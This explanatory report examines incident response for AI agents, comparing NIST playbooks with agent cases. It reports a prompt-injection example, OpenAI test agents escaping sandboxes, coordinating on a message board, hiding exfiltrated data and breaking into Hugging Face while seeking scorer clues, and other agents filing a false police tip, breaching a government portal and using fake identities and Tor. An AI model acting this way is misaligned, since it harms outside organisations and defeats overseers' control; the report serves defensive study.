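# Incident response for compromised AI agents: where existing playbooks hold and where they fail

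## Incident response, AI agents and the assumptions that playbooks make

Incident response (IR) is the work of preparing for, detecting, investigating, containing and recovering from security incidents in computer systems. Many organisations write the steps down in advance, in procedures called playbooks, so that whoever is on duty when a password leaks or ransomware encrypts a laptop's files does not have to invent a plan on the spot.

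Organisations now also use AI agents. An AI agent is a language model that software runs in a loop, with permission to use tools and act on other systems, such as by reading a database or sending an email. Attackers can turn an agent against its owner, and an agent can also overstep its limits with no attacker involved. In both cases, responders are dealing with a system that holds real permissions and may act differently when it gets the same input again. Incident responders disagree about how much of their existing procedure still works for agents. One reason to think much of it might is that human intruders are also unpredictable.

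### The life cycle in NIST's guidance

The standard American reference on incident response is Special Publication 800-61, from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US agency for measurement and technical standards. The current edition, Revision 3, is *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (2025), by Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues. *800-61 and potential updates for AI cybersecurity incidents* (Nelson, 2026) traces the series back to a 1991 NIST publication. NIST now plans changes to cover attacks on AI.

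Revision 3 defines an event as anything observable that happens on computing equipment, such as a login. It defines an incident as an occurrence that endangers, without lawful authority, the confidentiality, integrity or availability of information or an information system, or that breaks, or is about to break, a law, security policy or acceptable-use policy. This definition does not require an attacker, although all seven examples that Nelson and colleagues list begin with one.

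The previous edition, from 2012, described a cycle of four phases: preparation; detection and analysis; containment, eradication and recovery; and post-incident activity. This suited a time when incidents were fairly rare and narrow in scope, and teams usually finished their work within a day or two. Recovery now often takes weeks or months, so Nelson and colleagues spread incident response across the six functions of NIST's general Cybersecurity Framework.

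| Function | What people do under it | Phase in the 2012 edition |
|---|---|---|
| Govern | Set strategy and policy, including who may shut a system down | Preparation |
| Identify | Understand current risks; collect lessons and turn them into improvements | Preparation; post-incident activity |
| Protect | Put safeguards in place | Preparation |
| Detect | Find and analyse possible attacks | Detection and analysis |
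| Respond | Triage, investigate, preserve evidence, notify, contain, eradicate | Containment, eradication and recovery |
| Recover | Restore systems and confirm that they work | Containment, eradication and recovery |

Govern, Identify and Protect continue whether or not there is an incident. Incident response itself consists of Detect, Respond and Recover, and teams feed back lessons from every function as soon as they learn them.

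Most of the difficulty falls under Respond. Investigators have to establish the sequence of events, which systems each event involved, and the root cause. They also have to estimate the incident's size, which means searching systems with no reported problems. Nelson and colleagues warn that a superficial search can let an incident continue elsewhere indefinitely. Containment stops the spread. Eradication then removes what the intruder left behind and closes the way in, and recovery restores systems from clean backups or rebuilds them. Some of these aims conflict. A team can learn more by leaving an attacker in place and watching, but this is riskier than cutting off access immediately.

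Revision 3 contains little on how to carry any of this out, because the details change too often and differ too much between organisations for one static document. It refers readers instead to playbooks, which set out concrete steps for people to perform in a given situation. Its example is the *Cybersecurity Incident & Vulnerability Response Playbooks* (2021), which the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) wrote for civilian federal agencies and based on the older four phases.

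Digital forensics adds rules for handling data during incident response. *Guide to Integrating Forensic Techniques into Incident Response* (Kent, Chevalier and colleagues, 2006) defines it as the application of science to identifying, collecting, examining and analysing data while preserving the data's integrity and keeping a strict chain of custody, which is a record of who held each item and what they did with it. The process has four phases (collection, examination, analysis and reporting), and data must be collected carefully so that the reported findings can withstand a challenge. For example, a responder copies a laptop's memory and disk before anyone wipes it. Few incidents go through the full process. Nelson and colleagues note that most malware cases never lead to a prosecution, but they still treat the collected data as evidence, meaning grounds for believing or disbelieving something.

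### A stolen email account, step by step

Suppose a stranger has got hold of an accounts clerk's password and is using the clerk's mailbox. Microsoft's *Responding to a compromised email account* covers exactly this case, and NCSC-FI, Finland's national cyber security centre, publishes similar advice. Put together, the work runs like this:

1. Notice the signs. Mail has gone missing, the Sent folder holds messages the clerk never wrote, or a new inbox rule forwards everything to an unknown address.
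2. Lock the account. Responders disable it until the investigation is over. If they cannot, they reset the password, and they do not email the new one to the clerk, since the intruder may be reading. They also revoke every open session, so that a login the intruder already has stops working.
3. Remove the footholds. The intruder may have registered a phone for two-step login, approved an application, acquired an administrator role or set up mail forwarding, and any one of these can bring the intruder back.
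4. Read the logs. Sign-in records give the network address, place and time of each login. The audit log, searched from just before the first suspicious act, gives the documents that the intruder opened or copied, and a message trace gives the emails sent.
5. Warn and report. NCSC-FI wants the recipients of any malicious email to hear about it as soon as possible, and asks for reports to itself, the police and the data protection authority.
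6. Return the account to service, with a new password and with any block on sending lifted.

Responders treat an infected laptop in much the same way, but they disconnect it from the network rather than disable an account, and do a clean reinstallation rather than reset a password. The order of these steps is less settled against a skilled intruder. CISA cautions that some adversaries watch the defenders and change methods when they see a response begin, so a team may have to weigh locking one compromised account immediately against finding all the compromised accounts first.

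### What the familiar playbook takes for granted

Anyone who follows those six steps relies on five things being true.

1. There is an intruder. CISA reserves its incident playbook for "confirmed malicious cyber activity" and excludes incidents that people believe to come from unintentional behaviour only. The questions it sets investigators concern an adversary: how they got in, how they keep their access, which accounts they hold. The agency's newer software, CISA's *Eviction Strategies Tool*, takes a description of a threat actor's techniques and returns countermeasures for throwing that actor out. RockCyber's *AI Incident Response Playbook* (2026), from a security consultant's site, has the assumption in its first line: the usual plan expects a human who phishes a password, moves from system to system, takes data and leaves traces.

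2. Responders can isolate the compromised thing. An account has an off switch and a laptop has a network connection to cut. Isolating affected systems and network segments comes first in the list of containment activities that CISA gives, along with a reminder to consider how the organisation will keep working in the meantime.

3. The logs show what happened. The investigating team builds a timeline, and CISA expects that timeline to account for all of the adversary's activity on the network. It pairs each kind of hostile act with the records likely to reveal it, such as authentication logs for stolen credentials. In the clerk's case a login from an unfamiliar place is what separates the stranger's actions from the clerk's own.

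4. Responders can reproduce the cause. In a post on incident response for AI, Microsoft describes the traditional routine as a replay, in which responders trace a known path through the code, find the defect, and see the same input produce the same bad output. A related habit appears after the clean-up, when CISA suggests that advanced teams imitate the intruder's techniques to check that the new defences work.

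5. A patch removes it. "Patch" here has to include a changed password or a machine rebuilt from a clean copy, as well as a software update. Once the hole is closed the old attack fails, and the failure is the proof. Nelson and colleagues accordingly want the root cause remedied before a restored system goes back into production.

### The parts of an AI agent and one turn of its loop

*From Prompts to Pwns* (Lynch and Harang, 2025) calls an AI application an agent if it feeds the model's output back in as new input, or if the AI uses authority a user has delegated to it. An agent that answers email on someone's behalf typically does both.

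The model takes in text and produces text. The harness is the ordinary software around it that builds the model's prompts, runs its tool calls and keeps its memory. Tools are the functions the harness makes available, such as searching a customer database or sending a message. Memory is text that the harness saves from one run and adds to the model's prompt in a later one. Retrieved documents are the pages, tickets and files that the agent fetches as it works, and people outside the organisation may have written some of them.

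The agent also has an identity, meaning the account, keys and tokens it uses to access other systems. Saul (2026), in *Incident Response Preparation for AI Systems*, finds that AI systems create identities that never appear in the inventories responders work from. Robert Saul runs the Amazon Web Services team that helps customers with security incidents, so he sees this gap in his own work, but he gives no figure for how common it is.

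These parts may belong to different organisations. The model often runs on the servers of the company that supplies it (the provider), while the harness and the identity belong to the organisation that puts the agent into use (the deployer).

At the start of each turn of the loop, the harness assembles one long text containing the deployer's standing instructions, the task, descriptions of the tools, anything relevant from memory, and the documents and results received so far. It sends this text to the model, which writes a reply. The reply may open with a reasoning trace (text in which the model works towards a decision), and it ends in either a final answer or a tool call, such as a request to look up a customer. If it ends in a tool call, the harness runs the call under the agent's identity, adds the result to the text and starts the next turn. The ordered record of inputs, reasoning,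 tool calls and results is the run's trajectory. Two runs from the same starting text can differ because the model usually chooses its words partly at random.

The deployer's instructions and a stranger's web page reach the model in the same stream of text, and the model cannot reliably tell which of them has authority. In a prompt injection attack, someone exploits this by planting text that the agent will read and follow as an instruction. Lynch and Harang, members of the NVIDIA team that attacks AI systems to find their weaknesses, advise deployers to assume that an attacker can control the model and to be very careful about which tools they give it.

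*AI Incident Management* (Raunak and Cihon, 2026) classes prompt injection as an attack on AI, alongside model theft and the poisoning of training data. It places harm that an AI system causes without a security compromise in a separate category. This category includes control incidents, in which an agent breaks the limits set for it although neither its operator nor an attacker told it to. NIST's request for information on securing agents covered both categories, and *Securing AI Agent Systems* (Wallsten and Lam, 2026) counts more than 80 substantive replies.

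### A support agent that leaks customer records

In a hypothetical example, an online shop's support agent handles 2,000 tickets a day. For each ticket, the agent reads a help article on refunds, looks up the customer in the shop's database and sends a reply by email. Someone has planted an instruction in the article that tells any AI reading it to email customer records to an outside address. The agent usually ignores the instruction and answers the ticket, but about once in every 100 readings it follows it.

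If the agent reads each ticket once, that comes to roughly 20 leaks a day among 2,000 ordinary replies. The agent sends each one from its own account, with valid credentials, through the same tool it uses for everything else. The shop might first learn of the leaks when a customer asks how a stranger got their home address.

The agent meets all three conditions of what the programmer Simon Willison calls the "lethal trifecta". Lumenova AI's *AI Agents Are Under Attack* (2026) lists them as access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and the ability to send data out. The article counts as untrusted, even though it is on the shop's own website, because someone else was able to add text to it.

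### Three views of what responders need

In May 2026 NIST held a workshop on incidents in which AI is the target or the source of the harm. The abstracts in its programme, *Speakers, Presenters, Panelists*, give a fair picture of how practitioners' views differ.

One view is that existing plans are enough, because an agent is just another piece of IT with accounts, logs and an owner. Saul comes close to this view in his abstract, which calls the work "not a new discipline" and describes it as the same planning cycle applied to new assets, but he also thinks each phase needs rethinking.

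Kyriakos Lambros of Zenity, an agent-security company, holds instead that the incident response life cycle still applies but existing plans need specific repairs. Lambros argues that agents create one gap each in detection, containment, recovery and forensics.

The remaining view is that agents need a new discipline, because methods made for human intruders and fixed code do not apply to them. Lambros describes this view in order to reject it. James Perry, head of incident response at the security company CrowdStrike, agrees only in part, writing that traditional methods were not designed for short-lived and often unlogged AI infrastructure.

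## The Hugging Face intrusion of July 2026, from first alert to named source

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Both companies have since published detailed accounts of their response, making this the best-documented agent incident so far and a fair test of how many existing procedures still work. Hugging Face treated it as a break-in by an unknown attacker, while for OpenAI it was a control incident, since nobody had told the agents to attack a real company.

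The agents were taking ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent must write a working attack on software with a known flaw. OpenAI wanted to measure the most its models could do, so it switched off the safeguards that normally stop them from hacking. It relied instead on sandboxes, closed environments that in this case had no direct access to the internet.

### Early warnings at OpenAI

OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), published on 26 August, traces the intrusion to events in training two months before it. On 8 May, an agent received a spreadsheet task that required files from the internet, which it could not reach. It tried to get online through an internal server that supplied agents with software packages. The attempt failed, but the agent left a file on the server. Four days later, another agent left a note there asking for a file it was missing. More agents found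 the notes and added their own, and the server became a message board, which nobody at OpenAI had planned.

OpenAI staff came across the problem three times before the intrusion:

- On 26 May an internal team saw an agent using the message board and noticed agents reaching the internet against the rules.
- On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert about scanning on the internal network. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym run and found that the agents were using the package server as a message board. The on-call staff advised that the run did not have to stop.
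- On 5 July responders looked into a crash of the package server, which the agents' traffic had caused the night before. They found that someone or something had gained administrator access to it.

On 5 July OpenAI followed standard practice by taking the server offline, preserving its storage and revoking the agents' credentials. By the next day it had wiped the old messages, closed the known weaknesses, got a rebuilt server running and reported the flaw to the software's maker. It restarted the tests on 7 July. Just after midnight UTC on 8 July, agents were on the internet again, and by that afternoon they had a new message board.

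The clean-up removed what the agents had left behind, but the same kind of agents then went back to the same kind of task. The model behind most of the later activity was a research prototype that OpenAI had trained to be unusually persistent, and some of that training took place while the first message board was in use. The test, ExploitGym, also made things worse. Of its 898 tasks, 198 have never been solved by any model in OpenAI's runs, and those 198 accounted for 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board.

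Responders had identified the message board on 27 June, but OpenAI writes that in early July the leaders responsible for detection and response did not know about the board or understand its significance. OpenAI also had automated monitors that read agents' reasoning traces, but these mainly covered internal coding work, not research runs. The company states that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. That may be right, but the 27 June alert also reached people in time, and they let the run continue.

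### Inside Hugging Face, 10 to 13 July

OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in the new round of tests. About 1,200 of them used the message board, and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. These figures come from *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). The three work for METR and Redwood Research, two nonprofits that study risks from AI. They spent six days at OpenAI examining more than 70,000 messages and files from the board and about 1,300 trajectories, and AI agents did much of the reading.

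Several agents had inferred that Hugging Face might host material related to the test. On 10 July one of them found 14 working Hugging Face user credentials in a public dataset and posted them to the board. Early on 11 July an agent retrieved internal data from a Hugging Face server, and by the afternoon agents were running their own commands there. Less than 13 hours later, they had administrator-level access to several groups of servers. According to OpenAI's final tally, agents ran code on 41 data-processing workers, compromised a range of production credentials, and downloaded four private code repositories.

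At about 01:30 UTC on 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped at the same moment, and all eleven of the attack's apparent coordinators were gone by early that day. Wijk and colleagues do not know why, but think some outside process probably killed the runs. The attack was already fading when Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents on 13 July, so it is hard to say how well the same lockout would have worked against all 700.

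### Hugging Face's response

The main attack happened on a weekend. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on Thursday 16 July, the first alert came from a system that uses a language model to separate real signs of trouble from routine security data. Several signals together revealed the compromise. The last agent action that Hugging Face recovered was at 14:14 UTC on Monday 13 July, after its security team had cut network access. This was about two and a half days after an agent first got data out of a production server.

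Hugging Face could have caught the intrusion sooner. Its security tools produced warnings during the attack, as noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* recounts, but nobody connected them in time and their priority stayed too low. Hugging Face has since changed its alerting so that a serious signal reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week.

The rest of the response resembled the cleanup after a human intrusion. Hugging Face closed the weaknesses that had let the agents in, removed their footholds and rebuilt the compromised machines. It cancelled the affected credentials and issued new ones, then began replacing others as a precaution. It also hired outside forensic specialists, reported the intrusion to law enforcement and advised its users to replace their own access tokens.

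Responders rebuilt about a third of Hugging Face's infrastructure, according to Red Sky Alliance's *Rebuilding Hugging Face*. It relays findings from the *Hugging Face Incident Initial Post-Mortem* (2026) by the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, with input from Hugging Face. The agents had scattered code from the benchmark across the servers. The code looked so much like a rootkit (malware that hides itself to keep control of a machine) that responders rebuilt every system they had doubts about.

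### Reconstructing 17,600 actions

Hugging Face published its full reconstruction, *Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion: technical timeline*, on 27 July. Schneier (2026) quotes the central passage in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*. Hugging Face recovered about 17,600 actions, dated from 02:28 UTC on 9 July to 14:14 UTC on 13 July, and grouped them into about 6,280 clusters.

Most of this detail came from a sandbox that belonged to neither company. A customer of Modal, a cloud computing provider, was running it on the public internet, and the agents had taken it over as their base. While Hugging Face was working to stop the intrusion, it retrieved some of the agents' logs from the sandbox, then matched the entries against records from its own servers. Hugging Face's own logs could show only what reached its systems, and much of the agents' work happened elsewhere, so the reconstruction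 depended on logs that the company had no routine access to and that the agents had not deleted.

The records also had to be decoded, because the agents had disguised much of what they sent. noze reports that a simple search of the logs turned up only a quarter of the stolen secrets that Hugging Face eventually found. Hugging Face found the rest by reproducing the agents' encoding, which was easier because the agents had often left their encryption keys behind. After commercial models blocked its requests, Hugging Face used a language model on its own hardware for the analysis. It says this took hours rather than the usual days.

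| Date | Recovered actions | Main activity |
|---|---:|---|
| 9 July | 3,779 | Leaving OpenAI's sandbox and setting up a base |
| 10 July | 1,135 | Looking for ways in |
| 11 July | 7,677 | Entering Hugging Face and spreading |
| 12 July | 3,892 | Using stolen credentials on the internal network |
| 13 July | 1,130 | Copying data out, trying to keep access, cleaning up |

The total covers the whole campaign, including two days before the agents got in, so it is not the number of attacks on Hugging Face. Only about 12,700 of the actions date from 11 July or later. The total includes only the actions Hugging Face could recover, so the true number is probably higher.

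### How the two companies made the connection

In its disclosure of 16 July, Hugging Face described the attacker's behaviour but could not name the model or the operator. It suggested that the model was either a commercial one with its safeguards bypassed or an open-weight one, which anyone can download and run. In both cases, it assumed that somebody was using the model to attack. On 17 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face, but only as a customer asking whether the breach had affected its data.

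OpenAI's next alert, at 12:03 UTC on Sunday 19 July, was for unusual activity around the package server, where agents were now attacking OpenAI's own infrastructure. At first nothing tied it to Hugging Face. Responders began stopping the ExploitGym runs at 17:37, five and a half hours later. In the meantime, agents had read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for OpenAI's security monitoring tool, and had taken over a machine in OpenAI's cloud environment.

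The investigation led to an account on an outside storage service where agents had been storing files. On 20 July responders found Hugging Face credentials among those files and asked Hugging Face to cancel them. Hugging Face replied that it had already rotated two of them while responding to its own intrusion. Its investigators had also found the network name of OpenAI's package server and the same storage account. From these three matches, the companies concluded that they were probably investigating the same incident. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, says his favourite detail is that OpenAI learned it was responsible by asking Hugging Face to cancel keys that Hugging Face had already cancelled.

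None of the three matches required knowledge of how language models work, because credentials, hostnames and accounts are ordinary indicators of compromise. The network name alone would have been weak evidence, since intruders often route traffic through other victims' machines. Each company held part of the evidence, and they identified the source by comparing what they had a week after the intrusion ended.

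OpenAI's containment took longer than its investigation of the link. In the first hours of 20 July, responders deleted 22 agent-created administrator accounts and disabled 311 software repositories that had served as message boards. They then blocked all runs of ExploitGym and began rebuilding the compromised systems. By 23 July they had shut down all known work involving the research model and closely related models, and had locked away the model files. On 29 July they found and shut down another version of the model.

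### How the public account changed

On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) named its models as the source of the intrusion in *OpenAI and Hugging Face partner to address security incident during model evaluation*, and it added corrections and details over the following week. The first published answers to most questions about the intrusion were incomplete.

| Question | Early answer | Later answer |
|---|---|---|
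| Who ran the agents? | Unknown (16 July) | OpenAI, in an internal test (21 July) |
| Which models? | GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable "pre-release" model (21 July) | The second was a research prototype never meant for release (28 July). It accounted for about 95% of the agents involved (26 August) |
| How many agents? | "An autonomous AI agent" (27 July) | About 700 (26 August) |
| What were they after? | Solutions to the test (21 and 27 July) | Mainly clues about how the test was scored (26 August) |
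| Which other services did they enter? | None named (21 July) | Four accounts on four services (28 July) |
| When did OpenAI first notice? | Its security team "discovered this anomalous activity internally" (21 July) | Staff had seen related activity on 26 May, 27 June and 5 July (26 August) |

Some of these changes came from better evidence. Hugging Face could see what the agents took and reasonably inferred that they wanted the answers. Wijk and colleagues had the reasoning traces, which showed that the agents could already work out the answers but expected an automated scorer to check how they had got them. OpenAI had not set up any such check. The last row is different, because OpenAI already had the May and June observations in its records when it wrote its July statement, though it may not yet have connected them.

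The description of the stolen data also changed. In the version of Hugging Face's timeline that Schneier quotes, the only customer content that agents accessed was five datasets whose names and files "suggest a connection" to the test. skybrian's *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face* reproduces what appears to be an earlier wording, which states that the five datasets held solutions. Red Sky Alliance reports three partial datasets. Hugging Face also found no sign of bulk extraction from one internal database. Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* warns that finding no bulk extraction in the logs someone reviewed does not mean that no data left. The four code repositories in OpenAI's August tally support this warning, although they held Hugging Face's own code, not customer content.

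Some parts of the final version are better supported than others. The two companies worked from different records, which mostly agree where they overlap. For example, the agents' trajectories confirm that Hugging Face cut them off on 13 July. The account of the missed warnings, however, rests on OpenAI's report, because Wijk and colleagues had no mandate to examine OpenAI's safeguards, its investigation or the later attack on its own systems. The report seems credible on this point because it is unflattering to OpenAI, but it may not be complete.

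### Which ordinary steps worked

Credential rotation worked as intended. Wijk and colleagues quote agents that ran into cancelled keys on 13 July. One concluded that its key was invalid and posted on the message board that this route no longer worked. Another thought the service was overloaded and decided to wait. These are only a few agents, and the main coordinators had already gone, but a cancelled key stopped these agents as it would stop a person. Rotation also has a familiar weakness. Anyone who holds a signing key can issue new credentials, and agents at both companies had stolen signing keys. On 19 July, agents built on a different model found one that earlier agents had left in OpenAI's storage and used it to regain administrator access. Responders have to replace signing keys along with the credentials made from them.

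Rebuilding worked at Hugging Face but not at OpenAI. Hugging Face could replace a suspect server with a clean one without understanding the agents, because they were outside the company and it had cut their connection. When OpenAI rebuilt its package server on 6 July, the source of the problem was inside the company, and OpenAI restarted it the next day. NIST advises fixing the root cause first, which applied here too, but OpenAI treated the software flaw as the whole cause when the models and the unsolvable tasks were also part of it.

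Log analysis also worked, in that it produced a detailed timeline. The Cloud Security Alliance lists AI-assisted reconstruction among the steps that succeeded, alongside mass credential rotation and replacing servers instead of repairing them. In the passages that skybrian reproduces, Hugging Face says a capable human could have found and used the same weaknesses. The attack differed from a human's in its volume. Most of the 17,600 actions led nowhere, and the few that mattered were hard to pick out, both during the attack and afterwards.

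The worst failures came earlier, when people judged how serious the alerts were. Hugging Face's warnings stayed at too low a priority over a weekend, which also happens in many intrusions by humans. OpenAI's responders knew on 27 June what the agents were doing and still saw no need to stop them. OpenAI now accepts that such behaviour does not always fit its categories of safety incident and security incident, and it is writing rules on who must respond and who may halt a run. It has also reversed the default for the most severe alerts from its monitoring of reasoning traces, so staff are now expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

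## Recognising an agent incident and deciding what kind it is

The agents that attacked Hugging Face broke into servers, ran their own code and stole keys, so security tools had something to detect. An agent that stays inside its permissions leaves much less for them to detect. The shop's support agent, for example, leaks records with its own key and its usual tools, and no malware runs. The records go to an unusual outside address, but the agent writes to customers all day and many of their addresses are new. The address won't be on any list of known indicators of compromise unless the attacker has used it against someone else.

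Real cases can be just as hard to notice. Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* describes a local government's property map that sends working access tokens to visitors' browsers. During a test, Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 used these tokens to query the map's server directly and got data that people normally pay for. The tokens were valid, so the server's login records probably looked normal.

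According to a summary by the trade news site ExecutiveGov, NIST's report on its May 2026 workshop warns that monitoring of networks, devices and accounts may miss prompt injection, changes in a model's behaviour and unauthorised actions by agents. Japan AISI, the Japanese government's AI safety institute, makes a similar criticism of frameworks such as NIST's 800-61, and adds that responders who cannot tell how far an incident reaches may shut down more than they need to. Both describe a gap that practitioners expect, but neither gives a figure for how often ordinary monitoring misses an agent incident.

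### Signals that remain, and what they miss

One remaining signal is an unusual sequence of tool calls. The support agent normally sends one email per ticket, so a second one should trigger an alert. This works for narrow, repetitive jobs, but a coding or research agent has no regular order of work, so most alerts on unusual sequences would be false. Even for the support agent, the sequence can look normal if the agent sends the records in place of its reply. To catch this, the shop also has to check who received the email.

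Responders can also look for access that the task does not need. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that watches for a model probing its test environment, trying to escape it or unexpectedly getting online. The classifier blocks the action before the tool call runs, ends the task and alerts a person. But someone first has to decide what is out of bounds. Saul (2026) advises teams to write down, before any incident, how each AI system fails and where a compromise could look like "normal" behaviour.

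Decoys, also called canaries, require less knowledge of the agent's task. A canary is a file, account or key that no legitimate job requires, so any use of it is a warning. US agencies recommended canaries in October 2026 to catch agents that have left their boundaries, according to National Law Review. Canaries produce few false alarms, but they only catch an agent that looks beyond the resources it needs for its job. The support agent leaks records from the database it uses every day, so it would never touch a canary.

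That leaves reports from outsiders, which depend on someone noticing the agent's action, recognising it as a problem and knowing whom to tell. The shop's customer can complain to the shop, but someone who receives an anonymous web form submission from an agent may not know that an agent sent it.

### How long real cases went unnoticed

Several of the cases that companies disclosed in 2026 went unnoticed at the time. The operators found them weeks or months later by searching old records.

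| Case | Agent acted | Operator found out | Affected party heard from operator |
|---|---|---|---|
| False tip to Philadelphia police (Anthropic) | 18 July | 28 September | 7 October |
| Medicare statistics portal, Australia (OpenAI) | 19 June, local time | By 12 August | 10 September |
| Three unnamed companies (Google) | May | Late July, from a test vendor | Google gave no date |
| An outside system, during a security test (Anthropic) | January | August | By 9 September |
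| An open-source project and other targets (UK AI Security Institute) | 25–28 July | 28 July | Before the institute published its report |

In the Philadelphia case, Anthropic had a small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. One page was about an unsolved murder. The model filled in the police tip form, writing that it recalled seeing someone who matched the description, although the page described no suspect. It left the name and contact fields blank. Anthropic found the submission 72 days later and told the police nine days after that, by the dates in The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder*. The police, who had not known about the tip, called the delay unacceptable. They then found the tip in their records, where it had been marked as spam and taken no further, as Anderson (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s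 Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved homicide*. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) includes this in a group of cases with "minimal real-world impact".

The Australian case left more ordinary traces. An OpenAI agent researching medical spending had failed to get non-public data from one health agency, so it tried a statistics portal run by another, Services Australia. It found that the portal's public reporting page would pass commands to the server without a password, and used this to read internal program files and create a small test file. A sensor on the server could in principle have detected this activity, whoever was responsible. Jose and Thomas (2026) report in *Albanese calls OpenAI agent’s Medicare breach ‘unacceptable’* that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said investigators would examine why government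 systems had not detected it.

OpenAI notified Services Australia 83 days after the agent got in, or 84 counting from the US date, 18 June. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the delay from emails tabled in the Australian parliament. OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August, during a review of billions of agent runs, but did not email Services Australia for another 29 days. The email went to an inbox for security tips from the public, where staff first saw it almost 36 hours later. They confirmed the flaw on 15 September, and the prime minister's office heard nine days after the email arrived. The difficulty of spotting an agent's misbehaviour may explain the first eight weeks of the delay, but it does not explain the month after OpenAI had recorded the breach.

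Searches of old records can miss incidents. Anthropic started a review on 23 July and stopped all its cyber evaluations the same day. It used an AI agent to search about 141,000 transcripts and first reported three break-ins, the earliest from April. The search missed a set of runs that also had internet access. In August, staff collecting transcripts for METR came across those runs, which contained a fourth case, from January. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes the wider search that followed. A first pass over roughly 481 million transcripts flagged 9.2 million for signs of internet access, and Claude then reviewed those. The search found no further cases as severe as the first four. Few deployers could afford a search on this scale, and it covers only runs whose transcripts still exist.

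Google's delay is harder to measure. Its Gemini model entered three companies' systems in May, during tests by Irregular, a security vendor. Irregular says it told the AI developers in late July, and Google confirmed the case publicly in September, after a newspaper reported it. In The Business Times' *Google joins OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta in disclosing AI hacks*, a Google executive says the company made sure the three firms knew. The often-quoted four months is therefore the time between the break-ins and Google's public confirmation, and the firms may have heard earlier.

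The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, responded much better once it had an alert. According to its *Incident Report*, AISI's security monitoring flagged data leaving a test machine on the morning of 28 July through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. The evaluation team started reading the agent's activity within minutes and found that the agent had proposed malicious code to a real open-source project. Within an hour of the alert, staff had ended every run and isolated the machines.

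The behaviour had started on 25 July. AISI later catalogued 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs, including using fake identities to press a project maintainer into accepting the code, which the maintainer refused. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access, so going online was not itself suspicious, and it was not monitoring the evaluation live. The general network alarm went off because one agent used Tor to get around GitHub's restrictions. An agent that did the same things over an ordinary connection might have gone on for longer.

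### The comparison with insider threats

Security teams already deal with people who use legitimate access to do harm. Insider-threat programmes cover employees who copy the client list before resigning, make careless mistakes or are tricked by an outsider. These employees can all do harm without malware. If an agent is just another authorised insider, the existing playbook should cover it.

TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an opinion piece by a co-founder of the security company Mitiga, describes an agent as "an identity with credentials". It advises companies to learn each agent's normal behaviour from the logs of the systems it uses, then set alerts for departures from it. Good insider-threat programmes monitor staff in the same way.

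In some respects agents are easier to watch than employees. A support agent's job is much narrower than a clerk's, and the shop can record every step without invading anyone's privacy. The harness could block any email to an address other than the customer's address on the ticket. This rule would stop the leaks in the example without anyone needing to understand the model. An attacker could get around it by opening a ticket and having the records sent to the address on that ticket.

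The comparison with insider threats is weaker when responders need to know why something happened. Insider investigators interview people and look at motive and circumstances, such as a grievance or a job offer from a competitor. An agent has no such history, and responders have to check its own explanation like any other claim. Baselines are also less reliable. An employee's habits usually change slowly, whereas the support agent can read the same article 99 times without trouble and leak a customer's records the next time. Suspending one employee removes one actor, but a single fault can affect hundreds of agents at once, as it did at OpenAI.

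Insider methods also help only the organisation that runs the agent. The agents were outsiders to Services Australia and the Philadelphia police, so neither organisation had a baseline to compare them with or an account to suspend. The police spam filter worked without anyone knowing that the sender was an AI.

### Five kinds of agent incident

The kind of incident determines what responders should do first and who can help. NIST's proposed split between attacks on AI and harm from misuse or malfunction is too coarse to guide those decisions, and dividing incidents into five kinds is more practical.

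| Kind | Evidence that points to it | First action | Who to call |
|---|---|---|---|
| Injected instructions | The agent read text addressed to an AI, then did what the text asked | Suspend the tools that send data out; copy the text, then block its source | Whoever controls the source; the team that maintains the harness |
| Stolen agent credentials | The receiving system logged actions that have no matching tool call in the harness's record | Revoke the agent's keys and open sessions | The identity team; every service that accepts those keys |
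| Tampered component (memory, tool or model) | Someone changed a saved memory, a tool's code or description, or the model; odd behaviour appears in unrelated tasks | Pause every agent that uses the component; keep a copy before restoring a trusted version | The component's supplier, or the model provider |
| Over-broad permissions or ambiguous orders | The agent stayed within its orders as written, using access it did not need or a method nobody had ruled out | Withdraw the permission and suspend the task | The agent's owner, who approved the access and wrote the orders |
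| Uninstructed action | The agent worked around a block or rule, and nothing it read told it to | Stop the run and pause similar agents | The model provider; the agent's owner; anyone outside whose systems it touched |

The quickest check is for stolen credentials, because it only requires comparing the mail server's log with the harness's. If the shop's mail server recorded an email that the harness never sent, someone else is probably using the agent's key. If both logs show the email, the agent sent it, though the key may still have been stolen. The other kinds of incident take longer to tell apart because the agent itself took the action in all of them.

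Responders often need to contact people at different companies. ExecutiveGov notes that model providers, resellers and cloud companies may each hold technical records or be the only ones able to make a repair. Participants in the NIST workshop therefore wanted contracts to specify in advance who must notify whom and who must supply evidence.

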